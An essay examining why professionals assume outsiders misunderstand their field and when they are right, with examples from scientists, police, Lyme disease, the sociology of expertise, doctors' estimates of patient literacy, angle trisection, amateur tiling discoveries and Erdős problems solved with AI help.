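# Why professionals assume outsiders misunderstand their field, and when they are right

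## What professionals believe about outsiders

People who practise a profession commonly believe that everybody else misunderstands it. Many also believe that outsiders who disagree with them do so because of that misunderstanding, a belief referred to here as "the assumption". An outsider is anyone who judges a field's questions without its training or membership, so a physicist with opinions on epidemiology is as much an outsider to it as a bus driver is. The assumption gives a doctor a reason not to follow up a parent's hunch, and a journal editor a reason not to answer a letter from an unknown amateur.

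### How common the belief is

The best figures are for scientists. In 2009 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 2,533 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society for scientists of every discipline. Pew's *Public Praises Science; Scientists Fault Public, Media* reports that 85% of them called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. Pew surveyed 3,748 members in autumn 2014, and its *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* reports that 84% called the public's limited knowledge a major problem and another 14% called it a minor one. These are the views of AAAS members, not of all US scientists, and people who join a society with a public mission may worry more than their colleagues about what the public knows.

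The scientists had some grounds for their complaint. For the 2009 report, Pew also gave a separate sample of 1,005 adults a twelve-question science quiz. Most people did well on questions close to daily life, and 91% knew that doctors recommend aspirin to prevent heart attacks. But only 54% knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, and 46% knew that an electron is smaller than an atom.

Police officers feel much the same about their own work. Pew Research Center's *Behind the Badge* reports on 2016 surveys of 7,917 American officers and, separately, 4,538 adults. It found that 86% of officers said the public does not understand the risks and challenges of police work well, while 83% of the public said they do. On one question that could be checked, the results supported the officers. While 83% of the public believed that a typical officer fires a gun on duty, outside training, at least once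 in a career, only 27% of officers had ever done so.

In Pew Research Center's *Public, Veterans Agree*, 84% of veterans who served after the September 11, 2001 attacks said the public has little or no understanding of the problems people in the military face, and 71% of the public agreed.

Surveys like these cover few occupations, but the same belief turns up almost anywhere someone asks. On July 1, 2018, a Twitter user asked people what seems obvious within their profession but seems to be misunderstood by the general public. Doximity (2018), a networking site for doctors, collected some of the replies, mostly from medicine and science. A radiologist explained that radiologists are doctors and that the technicians who take the scans are not. An epidemiologist said that epidemiology has nothing to do with skin. Others explained that doctors should not screen for a disease just because they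 can, and that a procedure can fail even when everyone carries it out correctly. One person wanted the public to trust published research more, saying that vaccines are thoroughly researched and safe, while another wanted the public to trust it less, saying that most peer-reviewed science is wrong or seriously flawed.

Software testers took up the same question that month on Ministry of Testing's forum, in the thread *Sprint 6 What's something that seems obvious within your profession* (2018). One complained about users who find an obvious bug and ask where the testers were. Sometimes, the tester explained, the testers had reported the bug and the developers had chosen to leave it in. In those cases the user misunderstands how companies make software but is right that the program has a bug.

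### Three claims in one

The main problem with assuming that outsiders misunderstand a field is that it combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The claims are that outsiders know less about the field, that they disagree with its members because they know less, and that members can therefore set their criticism aside.

Professionals are usually right that outsiders know less about their field, as we would expect given professionals' years of training. Results from the quiz and the question about police guns both support this.

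The idea that ignorance causes the disagreement, which researchers on science communication call the deficit model, is much harder to establish. Some of the gaps that Pew measured in 2009 concern facts, such as whether humans evolved through natural processes, which 87% of the scientists but 32% of the public accepted. Others concern values. Ninety-three per cent of the scientists favoured using animals in research, against 52% of the public, and teaching biology can't settle how much animal suffering a medical advance is worth. Alan Leshner, then the chief executive of the AAAS, suggested in a commentary published with the survey (Pew Research Center, 2009) that scientists may fail to appreciate the ethical and political views through which the public filters scientific information. He advised them to show the public the respect that the public shows them. John Besley, who studies how the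 public sees science, was just as cautious about the next round of results, writing in *Scientists and public disagree, but let's not get too excited* (2015) that the acceptance of new technologies is rarely straightforward.

Outsiders also accuse professionals of misunderstanding the subject. In the 2014 survey, 67% of the public said that scientists lack a clear understanding of the health effects of genetically modified crops.

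The police survey allows a rough test of whether officers and the public disagree because the public doesn't know the job. Pew asked about the deaths of black Americans in encounters with the police, and 67% of officers called them isolated incidents, compared with 39% of the public. Among white officers, 72% saw isolated incidents, but 57% of black officers saw signs of a broader problem, close to the 60% among the public. Black and white officers bring different life experiences to the same job, so the figures don't show who is right about the deaths, but they make it hard to argue that knowledge of police work explains the gap between officers and the public.

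The discovery of Lyme disease shows that one of the three claims can be true in a case where another is false. In 1975 Polly Murray, an artist in Old Lyme, Connecticut, had four children with rashes and flu-like illnesses. Doctors had diagnosed one son with juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, and another had an unexplained swollen knee. The paediatrician told Murray that there was absolutely no link between the illnesses, according to Helfgott's *Ticked Off*. Murray had been ill on and off since the 1960s and by her own account had consulted more than 24 doctors, according to Aronowitz's history of the illness, *Lyme Disease* (1991). That autumn she rang a state health official. A second mother, Judith Mensch, contacted the state and the federal Centers for Disease Control to ask why her daughter and other local children were all being diagnosed with the same rare arthritis. Their reports reached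 Allen Steere, a rheumatologist in training at Yale.

The mothers had noticed too many cases in one place. Bourgeois and Hu (2024) write in *Hitchhiker’s Guide to Borrelia burgdorferi* that juvenile rheumatoid arthritis affects about one child in 10,000 and does not occur in clusters, so investigators who mapped the cases soon looked for an infection instead. About a quarter of the children remembered a ring-shaped or oval rash. By 1978 researchers had traced the illness to a tick, and in 1982 Willy Burgdorfer and colleagues found the bacterium that causes it.

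Murray and Mensch surely knew less medicine than the doctors they had consulted, but they disagreed because they had counted cases among neighbours as well as in their own families. The paediatrician who set Murray's suspicion aside was wrong to do so. Neither woman knew the cause, which professionals took seven years to find. The story is famous because the outsiders were right, so it can't show how often outsiders are right. It does show that a professional who has established that outsiders know less has not yet established that they disagree for that reason, or that they are wrong.

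### Four kinds of outsider, two kinds of expertise

Murray was a layperson in medicine, meaning an outsider with no specialist training relevant to the question, but she was not a random member of the public. Four kinds of outsider are worth distinguishing because they have different reasons for expecting to be heard.

An ordinary layperson has neither training in the field nor any special contact with it. Most respondents to a national survey are in this position on most questions. A person directly affected, such as a patient or a parent, usually has no training either, but has seen things that the professionals have not. An expert from another field brings real skills, and often confidence, to questions that those skills may not fit. A self-taught analyst has learned the field's literature or data without its formal training, and may know one part of it better than most members do while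 missing things that any student would know. These groups overlap, since a patient who spends two years reading medical journals is both affected and self-taught.

An expert from another field also helped with Lyme disease. European dermatologists had known since about 1910 of a spreading rash that follows tick bites, and by the early 1950s some were treating it with penicillin. The American rheumatologists who took up the Connecticut cases knew arthritis but were more or less outsiders when it came to the rash. They suspected that the cases were connected to it before they had seen it themselves. Aronowitz writes that Steere described the rash to a Yale dermatologist, who knew of a group of patients nearby whose rash a visiting Danish doctor had helped to identify.

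What outsiders can contribute to a field depends on what they know and how they know it. The standard terms for these differences come from two sociologists of science, Harry Collins and Robert Evans. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts with the example of a sociologist studying a group of physicists. The sociologist has no expertise in the physics at first, but after long enough among the physicists acquires interactional expertise, which is enough "to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse what they do. People with this kind of expertise can discuss a field competently with its members but can't do the work themselves. Doing the work and adding to the field requires contributory expertise.

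Collins used an imitation game to test whether people can talk like experts without doing the work. A judge with the expertise sends questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell them apart by their answers. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) reports that the early rounds involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Collins, who is not a physicist but had spent years among gravitational-wave researchers, then took the test posing as one of them. Jim Giles reported the result in *Nature* in 2006: of nine physicists who judged the answers, seven could not tell who the real physicist was and two picked Collins. *Expertise revisited I* calls these first experiments noisy and inefficient, and nine judges is a small number. Although Collins could pass for a physicist in conversation, he failed when he tried to do physics. *Expertise revisited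 I* describes his attempt to work out principles of gravitational-wave data analysis as "futile and, perhaps, misguided", and it ended in a heated argument with the physicists.

Contributory expertise does not require a certificate. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise", because a layman is by definition not an expert, and call people who have learned through long practice "experience-based experts". They argue that experience alone is not enough, since someone can have long experience of lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it, and that the relevant skill belongs to small groups rather than the population at large. They also hold that scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority on a technical question than other citizens, although experience in one field can sometimes carry over, as in managing a large project that involves many sciences.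 Other sociologists dispute parts of this scheme, but it is useful because it separates people who know the matter in hand from people who don't. Professions tend instead to separate people with credentials from people without them, a practice sociologists call boundary-work.

### Two readings of the same complaint

Two camps have strong and opposite explanations of why professionals complain about the public.

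Tom Nichols, who taught national security at the US Naval War College, takes the professionals' side in *The Death of Expertise* (2017). He considers public ignorance old and unsurprising, since nobody can know everything, but thinks people have become more confident in their uninformed opinions. He argues that they now believe equal rights make every opinion equally good, and take correction as an insult. He cites a 2014 poll, taken after Russia seized Crimea, in which only about one American in six could find Ukraine on a map. The further off people's guesses were, the more they favoured American military intervention. Nichols grants that experts make mistakes, some of them terrible, but argues that other experts usually find those mistakes, and that on any given question the expert is still more likely to be right than the layperson. A professional who accepts this argument can reasonably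 assume by default that outsiders misunderstand the field.

The poll is decent evidence that ignorance and opinion can be correlated. It is weaker evidence that one causes the other, because people who cannot find Ukraine on a map may differ from those who can in many ways besides their knowledge of geography.

The playwright George Bernard Shaw questioned the professionals' own motives. In *The Doctor's Dilemma*, first staged in 1906, an old doctor remarks that all professions are "conspiracies against the laity", and Shaw explains the charge in his preface. Surgeons earn money by operating, and Shaw thought it absurd to give anyone a financial interest in cutting off a patient's leg. He also argued that doctors know how often their colleagues blunder but keep quiet because they depend on the same silence about their own errors. People who believe they are unfit to judge medicine will not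 challenge that silence.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, pushed the argument further in the 1970s in *Medical Nemesis* and the essay "Disabling Professions". He considered money a side issue. He argued that the modern professions had won the power to decide what people need and the exclusive right to supply it, and that people who are told for long enough that they cannot heal, teach or house themselves lose the ability to do so. On this account, professionals partly cause the ignorance they complain about.

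The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Nichols asks whether the public knows less, while Shaw and Illich ask what professionals gain by saying so. A statement can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and a surgeon who makes money from amputations may be right that a particular leg has to come off. Motive does matter to the third claim, that criticism can be set aside, because a profession that gains by dismissing its critics is a poor judge of when to do so. But critics can be wrong too. Shaw understood how doctors made their money but was wrong about germs. The preface in which he sharply criticises surgeons' fees also has a section headed "Bacteriology as a Superstition", and he campaigned against vaccination for decades.

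## Why the assumption forms

People assume that outsiders misunderstand their field even in jobs where the assumption earns them nothing, so money, which Shaw blamed, can't be the only cause. Some of the other causes are good reasons for the belief, and some would produce it even if it were false.

### Outsiders are often wrong

The simplest explanation is that professionals have seen outsiders misunderstand their field. Many of the adults who took Pew's quiz did not know that antibiotics do not work against viruses, so a family doctor can expect patients with colds to ask for antibiotics every winter.

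Professionals also have evidence from their own training that outsiders misunderstand their field, since nearly all of them started with a layperson's ideas and had to give some up. Many physics students arrive believing that an object keeps moving only while something pushes it, as a supermarket trolley seems to, and need a good deal of practice to accept that friction stops the trolley. A physicist who later hears the same idea from a stranger already knows where it goes wrong.

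This inference is fair when the stranger really is making the beginner's mistake, but a sound point can resemble that mistake. Polly Murray probably sounded like one of the many parents who mistake a coincidence for a link between two sick children.

Professionals may also learn less about outsiders from their training than it seems. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found that people who had just learned a set of facts became worse at judging how many others would know them. Professionals who once made the same mistakes as the public may no longer know which ones are easy to make.

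### Competent outsiders stay quiet

Professionals do not meet a random sample of outsiders. People who misread material about a disease and think the doctors have missed something have more reason to write to a specialist than people who understand it and agree with the doctors. Outsiders who understand a subject and become fascinated by it may train and join the field, after which they no longer count as outsiders.

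The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people read carefully about a disease and 900 of them understand it. If one in 100 of those 900 writes to a specialist, and one in five of the 100 who misunderstood it does, the specialist gets nine sensible letters and 20 mistaken ones. About 69% of the letters are wrong, although 90% of the readers were right. The numbers are invented, but if mistaken readers are much more likely to write than the rest, the letters a specialist gets will give a misleading picture of readers as a whole.

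Many professionals mostly meet the outsiders who got something wrong. An emergency doctor sees people whose home remedies failed, but not those whose colds went away. Lawyers hear from clients who signed contracts without understanding them, because people who read theirs properly have less reason to call.

When competent outsiders do speak up, professionals may not realize they are outsiders. Most of the judges in the sociologist Harry Collins's imitation game could not pick him out as the non-physicist, so a physicist who talked with him at a conference could easily have taken him for a colleague.

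The strength of the skew in a real profession is hard to judge because outsiders who stay silent leave no record. The skew distorts the professional's view of outsiders in general. The specialist in the example is right to expect the next letter to be mistaken, since few letters turn out to be right, but would be wrong to expect the same of a patient who has noticed something and never written in.

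### Disagreement looks like a fault in the other person

Even a professional who met a perfectly representative sample of outsiders would tend to think that those who disagreed had misunderstood. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described this general habit in the 1990s and called it naive realism. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) explains how it works. People feel that they see things as they are, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to see them the same way. Because they believe the facts call for their own response, they explain disagreement by something about the other person, such as a character trait, self-interest or the influence of friends.

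Ross described the sequence in a talk covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*. People first assume their opponents would agree if someone told them how things really are. If the opponents still disagree after hearing the explanation, people decide the opponents must be biased. A doctor who explains a treatment to a reluctant patient can go through the same two stages.

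Psychologists have tested this mostly on political opponents. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, studied people on opposite sides of the abortion debate. Students read about cases such as a pregnant high-school girl, reported how much sympathy they felt, and guessed how much a typical supporter of each side would feel. A second study asked about a racially charged incident in Howard Beach, New York. The two sides did see many things differently, but far more often they overestimated their differences.

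Political opponents probably know about as much as each other, whereas a physicist knows far more physics than an amateur. So these experiments can't show that professionals are wrong to think their critics ignorant. They do suggest that a professional's feeling that a critic must have missed something is poor evidence, because the professional would have that feeling whether or not the critic had.

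*You don't know me, but i know you* (Pronin and colleagues, 2001) reports six studies of a related habit, the illusion of asymmetric insight. People tend to think they know others better than others know them. In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 11 how well they knew a close friend and how well the friend knew them, and they tended to give themselves the higher score. College roommates did the same, especially about private matters such as motives, and about unflattering qualities. Students who had just met and talked briefly thought they had learned more about their partner than the partner had learned about them.

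In one word game, participants filled in the gaps in fragments such as "g _ _ l" and then said how much the answers revealed about the person who wrote them. They generally thought other people's answers were revealing but their own were not.

The sixth study extended the finding from individuals to groups. Members of a group believed that their group understood rival groups better than the rivals understood it. Police officers and the public told Pew something very similar. That similarity doesn't make the officers' view an illusion, since they were right about how seldom police fire their guns. Two friends cannot both be right that they know the other better, but a profession can know more than the public about its own work. The illusion concerns knowledge of people, so a doctor may know far more than a parent about vaccines and still be wrong about why the parent refuses one.

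Psychologists disagree about what causes the illusion of asymmetric insight. Pronin and colleagues rejected naive realism as an explanation because it doesn't predict a stronger illusion for private and unflattering qualities. They proposed instead that people think of themselves as harder to know than others. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, think people come to see themselves as hard to know because they already believe they understand others better than others understand them. They offer two causes for that belief. People read ambiguous evidence about others as confirming what they already thought, so they overrate their own insight. They also exaggerate how much better they know themselves than they know anyone else, so they underrate what others know about them.

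Steglich-Petersen and Skipper argue from existing data rather than new experiments, but their point about ambiguous evidence applies well to professional life. An outsider may word a question clumsily because they are confused, or because they have a good idea but use the wrong vocabulary. A professional who expects confusion will usually assume the outsider is confused.

Making an effort to understand people we disagree with may not be enough. Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* describes a study in which people misjudged those they disagreed with, even though they looked for at least as much information about them as about those they agreed with.

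### Professions gain from the boundary

Gieryn (1983) developed a more careful version of Shaw's suspicion about motives in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, so Gieryn asked how scientists draw the line in public. They select features of science, such as its methods or values, and present them in a way that excludes rival activities. Gieryn called this boundary-work and argued that it helps scientists win authority and jobs, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference.

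His main example is John Tyndall, an Irish-born scientist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and gave popular lectures there. British science in the 1860s and 1870s offered few careers and little money. Tyndall wanted more of both, but two groups stood in his way.

One was the clergy. In a crisis, the government would ask the Church of England to call a day of national prayer, as it did over a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the public prayers said for him. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, to compare the death rates before and after. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious argument. In arguing against the clergy, Tyndall described science as useful and tied to observable facts, and he thought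 religion belonged to poetry and emotion.

The other group was the engineers, many of them self-taught, who had built the steam engines and telegraphs that the public admired. Many Britons doubted that this progress owed anything to scientific research. Tyndall distinguished science from engineering by describing science as theoretical, a search for causes that nobody can see. He said that brewers had learned "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", and so could not explain why a batch went sour. He also said that engineers wanted money while scientists wanted knowledge, and that asking for the practical value of science was like asking for the practical value of Homer's *Iliad*.

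Tyndall described science as practical when he argued with priests and as more than practical when he argued with engineers. Science is both practical and theoretical, and he stressed whichever side made the better contrast, so Gieryn does not accuse him of lying.

Tyndall was an outsider in one of these disputes. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade, a government department, on lighting Britain's lighthouses, which had traditionally been the engineers' job. He complained that the engineers were closed to new ideas from outside. They had built towers in the sea and saw him as a theorist. The Board took the engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

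Public spending on civil research had reached £2 million a year by 1914, and Gieryn thinks that arguments like Tyndall's helped. That is hard to prove, because much else changed in the same decades. A case study of one unusually eloquent man can't show how many scientists draw boundaries for gain, or whether they would think differently of outsiders if they gained nothing. But it shows that professionals' picture of their field can change with the rival they face, which is a reason for caution when they explain what their critics lack. Members of professions such as law have an even more direct stake, because jurisdiction, or recognised control over a kind of work, determines who may do it for pay.

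Gieryn's second example helps test the argument from motives. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal the strength of mental faculties such as benevolence or wit. The city's anatomists rejected it. Combe told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. He compared himself with Galileo and Newton, whose ideas experts had at first denied, and argued that the experts could not judge phrenology fairly because most of them had already shown contempt for it. The philosopher William Hamilton replied that it would be pointless to put the question to an ignorant public.

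Phrenologists claimed to have the only complete science of man, which threatened the anatomists' reputations and the university's division of subjects. Edinburgh University turned Combe down for its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section for phrenology. On Shaw's view of professions, these refusals look like a conspiracy against an outsider.

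But Hamilton had also made measurements. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton found the opposite. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements did not matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists were right that phrenology could not do what Combe claimed, whatever they stood to gain by saying so. The best evidence is that Combe protected his theory from a test. The outsiders were not wrong about everything, since physiologists later took up some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology.

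### The deficit model

Scientists also have a ready-made theory of why the public disagrees with them, the deficit model, which implies that people will agree once they have the facts. Naive realism would lead anyone to expect much the same of a person who disagreed with them, and the deficit model applies that expectation to a whole population.

If ignorance causes disagreement, as the theory holds, people who understand more science should agree more with one another. But a study in *Nature Climate Change*, described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, found that greater science literacy and numeracy went with a wider split over climate change between people of different cultural outlooks. Climate change is unusually political, though, and the theory may work well enough for questions that few people tie to their identity, such as whether antibiotics work on viruses.

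In *The Lure of Rationality* (2016), Molly Simis and colleagues asked why so many scientists still hold the deficit model when research on communication has found the matter more complicated. They suggested that scientific training leads people to expect audiences to process information rationally, and that graduate science programmes seldom teach anyone how to communicate with the public. They also argued that the model survives because it translates easily into policy, since a government that believes the public lacks knowledge can set out to educate people.

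There are data for part of this explanation. Scientists with a lower opinion of the social sciences were more likely to hold the deficit model, and scientists' belief in a deficit was closely tied to how they saw the public. These are correlations, so a low view of the public could lead scientists to the model, or the reverse.

### The public and the person in the room

Studies of doctors mostly find that they overestimate what their patients know, even though professionals think the public knows little.

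Storms, Aertgeerts and colleagues (2019), in *General practitioners' predictions of their own patients' health literacy*, studied 1,375 patients at 41 Belgian practices. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information about health. The patients filled in a questionnaire that sorted them into adequate, problematic and inadequate groups, and their GPs guessed which group each belonged to. The GPs put 90.3% of patients in the adequate group, compared with 63.6% based on the questionnaire, and four patients in the inadequate group, compared with 201. They were right about 60.9% of patients, guessed too high for 34.2% and too low for 4.9%. Guessing "adequate" for every patient would have been right slightly more often.

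*Physician overestimation of patient literacy* (Kelly and Haidet, 2007) compared the guesses of 12 doctors at a veterans' hospital in Houston with the scores of 100 patients on a test of reading medical words. The doctors overestimated the literacy of 54% of African American patients, 11% of white patients and 36% of the others, although scores did not differ significantly by race. If the doctors had simply looked down on their black patients, they would have underestimated them, so something else must explain the result. The small sample makes the exact percentages uncertain, but a difference this large between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

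Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *The Agreement between Patients’ and Healthcare Professionals’ Assessment of Patients’ Health Literacy*, reviewed seven such studies, including these two. In six of them, professionals often overrated patients whose literacy was limited. In the seventh, the doctors came fairly close, judging that 41% of patients had inadequate literacy, compared with 35% on a test.

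The pattern does not always hold. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors rated patients lower than the patients rated themselves in 39.0% of cases and higher in 22.9%. Some of that gap may come from patients overestimating their own abilities. But Storms and colleagues also relied on patients' own answers, and the GPs in that study still rated patients too high.

The usual explanation for overrating what outsiders understand is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated it at Stanford in 1990 in an experiment that *Tappers and Listeners* summarises. Some participants tapped the rhythm of a famous song on a table, and others tried to name the song. The tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners succeeded 2.5% of the time. The tappers could hear the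 tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking.

Tullis and Feder studied how the curse of knowledge develops as people learn. They gave 131 students the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, the students answered a question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. Tullis and Feder then compared the estimates with the scores of 100 students who had not studied. By the third round, the participants had learned the answers, but their estimates were further from the truth on average, and they were worse at telling easy questions from hard ones.

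Tullis and Feder found that making participants rely less on their own knowledge did not help. The problem was that learning the answers had removed a useful clue. Before you know the answers, a question that stumps you probably stumps other people too, but once you know all 40, they all seem easy. Earlier researchers had found that the curse of knowledge persisted even when people were warned about it or rewarded for ignoring what they knew.

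Trivia is very different from surgery, but Tullis and Feder cite studies in which teachers, who have much more practice at judging what others know, still expect too much of their students.

The same doctor can call the public ignorant and overestimate how much a patient understands, because the two judgements rest on different evidence. When asked about the public, the doctor thinks of survey results and the oddest patient of the year. With a patient who nods at the right moments, the doctor relies on a sense of what is obvious, and it seems obvious to a doctor that people should finish their antibiotics even if they feel better.

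Overrating what patients understand may even strengthen professionals' low opinion of the public. A doctor who explains a treatment in terms that are too difficult will later find that the patient got it wrong. The doctor thinks the explanation was clear and so blames the patient, which is the second stage of the sequence that Ross described. This account is plausible but not established, because its links come from separate studies, many of them with students. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt recommend teach-back, in which the doctor asks patients to explain the instructions in their own words to find out what they have understood.

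## Mathematics and physics: amateur proofs and theories

Mathematicians have a better reason than other professionals to ignore some outsiders, because they can prove that certain things are impossible. The best-known example is trisecting an angle, or dividing it into three equal parts, with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction works for every angle. But bisecting an angle with the same tools is easy, so trisecting one seems possible too, and amateurs have kept looking for a construction and sending mathematicians the results.

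Underwood Dudley, who taught at DePauw University, spent years collecting these attempts. He published them in 1987 as *A Budget of Trisections* and later, in a revised edition, as *The Trisectors*. Teaching notes from East Tennessee State University quote him as saying that he wanted to put an end to trisections and trisectors, but that this might be as impossible as trisecting the angle. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reported that he had warned geometry students in Oklahoma against the problem as a dangerous obsession.

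According to Dudley, the typical trisector was an older man who had heard of the problem at school, returned to it in retirement, and took "impossible" to mean that nobody had managed it yet. The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers*, from a website where volunteers answer maths questions, includes a similar doubt in a 1996 letter from a seventh-grade maths teacher. The teacher had found what looked like a trisection and asked whether trisection had been proved impossible or had just never been proved possible. Outside mathematics that would be a sensible question, since experts have called plenty of things impossible that turned out to be only difficult.

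### Why a trisection must fail

The proof turns a question about drawing into a question about numbers. The drawing starts with two points one unit apart, and each new point is where two lines drawn with a ruler, two circles drawn with a compass, or a line and a circle cross. Lines have first-degree equations and circles have second-degree ones, so finding where they cross takes only arithmetic and square roots.

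The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that it solves. The square root of 2 solves x² − 2 = 0, so it has degree two. Each new square root in a construction at most doubles the degree of the number system, and the degree of any number in the system divides the degree of the whole. Every length that a ruler and compass can produce therefore has a degree that is a power of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8.

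An angle of 60 degrees is easy to draw because it is the corner of an equilateral triangle. Anyone who could trisect it would have an angle of 20 degrees, and could then construct a length of cos 20° by marking off one unit along one side and dropping a perpendicular to the other. For every angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. If θ is 20 degrees and x is cos 20°, this becomes 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, because cos 60° is a half.

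The last step is to show that this cubic cannot be split into simpler equations with whole-number coefficients. If it could, at least one of its roots would be a fraction or a whole number. Substituting y for 2x gives y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, and the only fractions or whole numbers that could solve this equation are 1 and −1. Putting in 1 gives −3, and putting in −1 gives 1, so neither works. The number cos 20° therefore has degree three, which is not a power of two, so it cannot be constructed with ruler and compass.

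The theorem rules out only an exact method that works for every angle with an unmarked ruler and compass. Those tools can trisect 90 degrees, and a method credited to Archimedes trisects any angle with a ruler that carries two marks. There are also good approximations. *An angle trisection*, a page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes a five-step one from Dudley's book. For a 60-degree angle, it gives about 20.27 degrees instead of 20. On a drawing with sides ten centimetres long, the line is about half a millimetre off, roughly the width of a pencil lead, so the method's inventor could check it with a protractor and see nothing wrong.

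A mathematician who receives a trisection therefore needs to check only whether the sender claims to have done what the theorem rules out. If so, the mathematician knows the construction contains a mistake without having to find it. The rejection would be just as sound if the sender were a professor. Trisectors do misunderstand the field, as mathematicians assume, but mathematicians can reject the trisection without relying on that assumption.

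### Amateurs who found new tiles

In July 1975 Martin Gardner wrote in *Scientific American* about convex pentagons that tile the plane, meaning that their copies cover it without gaps or overlaps. The mathematician Richard Kershner had listed eight types in 1968 and stated that there were no others, but left out the proof because it was too laborious. A reader soon sent Gardner a ninth type. Marjorie Rice, a mother of five in San Diego who had studied no mathematics beyond high school, read about it and started searching for more at home. She invented her own notation for how the corners could meet, and by 1977 she had found four more types. Gardner passed her work to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician who learned to read the notation, confirmed the tilings and published them.

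David Smith, a retired print technician from Yorkshire, solved a more famous problem. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for a single shape that can cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern. In late 2022 Smith was experimenting with a 13-sided shape, later nicknamed the hat, on a computer and with pieces cut out of card. He could keep adding tiles, but he could not find a repeating pattern. He wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and with two others they released a proof in March 2023. Some people objected that the tilings also need mirror images of the hat. Within a few months the same team found a related shape that doesn't need them.

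Rice and Smith worked on questions that no theorem had settled. A professional had said that Rice's question was settled, but anyone who threw away her letter because the list was supposedly complete would have relied on a proof that nobody had seen. Wantzel's proof, by contrast, has been in print since 1837, and any mathematics student can follow it.

Rice and Smith also claimed no more than they could show. Rice's discoveries were easy to check, because whether a pentagon tiles the plane doesn't depend on how much theory its finder knows. Smith's shape was harder to check, because arranging card cutouts can't prove that a pattern never repeats. But he told Kaplan only that he had found something odd, and left the proof to people who knew how to write one. Trisectors, by contrast, typically believe that their own drawing proves their claim.

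### The Erdős problems

Nobody knows how many other readers of Gardner's column looked for pentagons and found none, so Rice's success is weak evidence of an amateur's odds. A website has since made it possible to estimate those odds for one group of problems.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website, erdosproblems.com, mainly for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he added a comment function in August 2025 and that strangers began discussing the problems there.

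Wouter van Doorn worked for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics about ten years earlier. In November 2025 he posted progress on Problem 1102, which concerns sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. He had worked it out without AI. The same day Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, replied that the argument had a flaw. The two went back and forth until Tao wrote that he now saw how the argument worked.

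Tao made a judgement that professionals often make about outsiders, and he was wrong. But he had objected to a particular step, so van Doorn could show where Tao had misread the proof. Van Doorn could not have done that if Tao had replied that the problem was too hard for someone without a degree.

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college after studying some mathematics, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first time an AI had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake,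 said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

People with far more resources had made the same mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site. The model had found existing solutions in the literature. A problem marked "open" on Bloom's site was one for which he knew of no solution, but an outsider can easily take the label to mean that nobody has solved it.

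On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price got a result on Erdős Problem 728 that held up. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × a. Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The proof restates the question in terms of the prime factors of certain large numbers, then uses a theorem that counts those factors by how often you carry a digit when adding a number to itself. A counting argument shows that some number in every large range has enough carries for all the primes that matter.

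Tao called the solution more or less autonomous and knew of no earlier one. He said the problem had stayed open because Erdős had worded it wrongly, and the website's users had worked out what he must have meant only a few months before. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also reports his warning that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty and that nobody has seriously tried many of the easier ones, so a problem can stay open for 50 years simply because it has had little attention.

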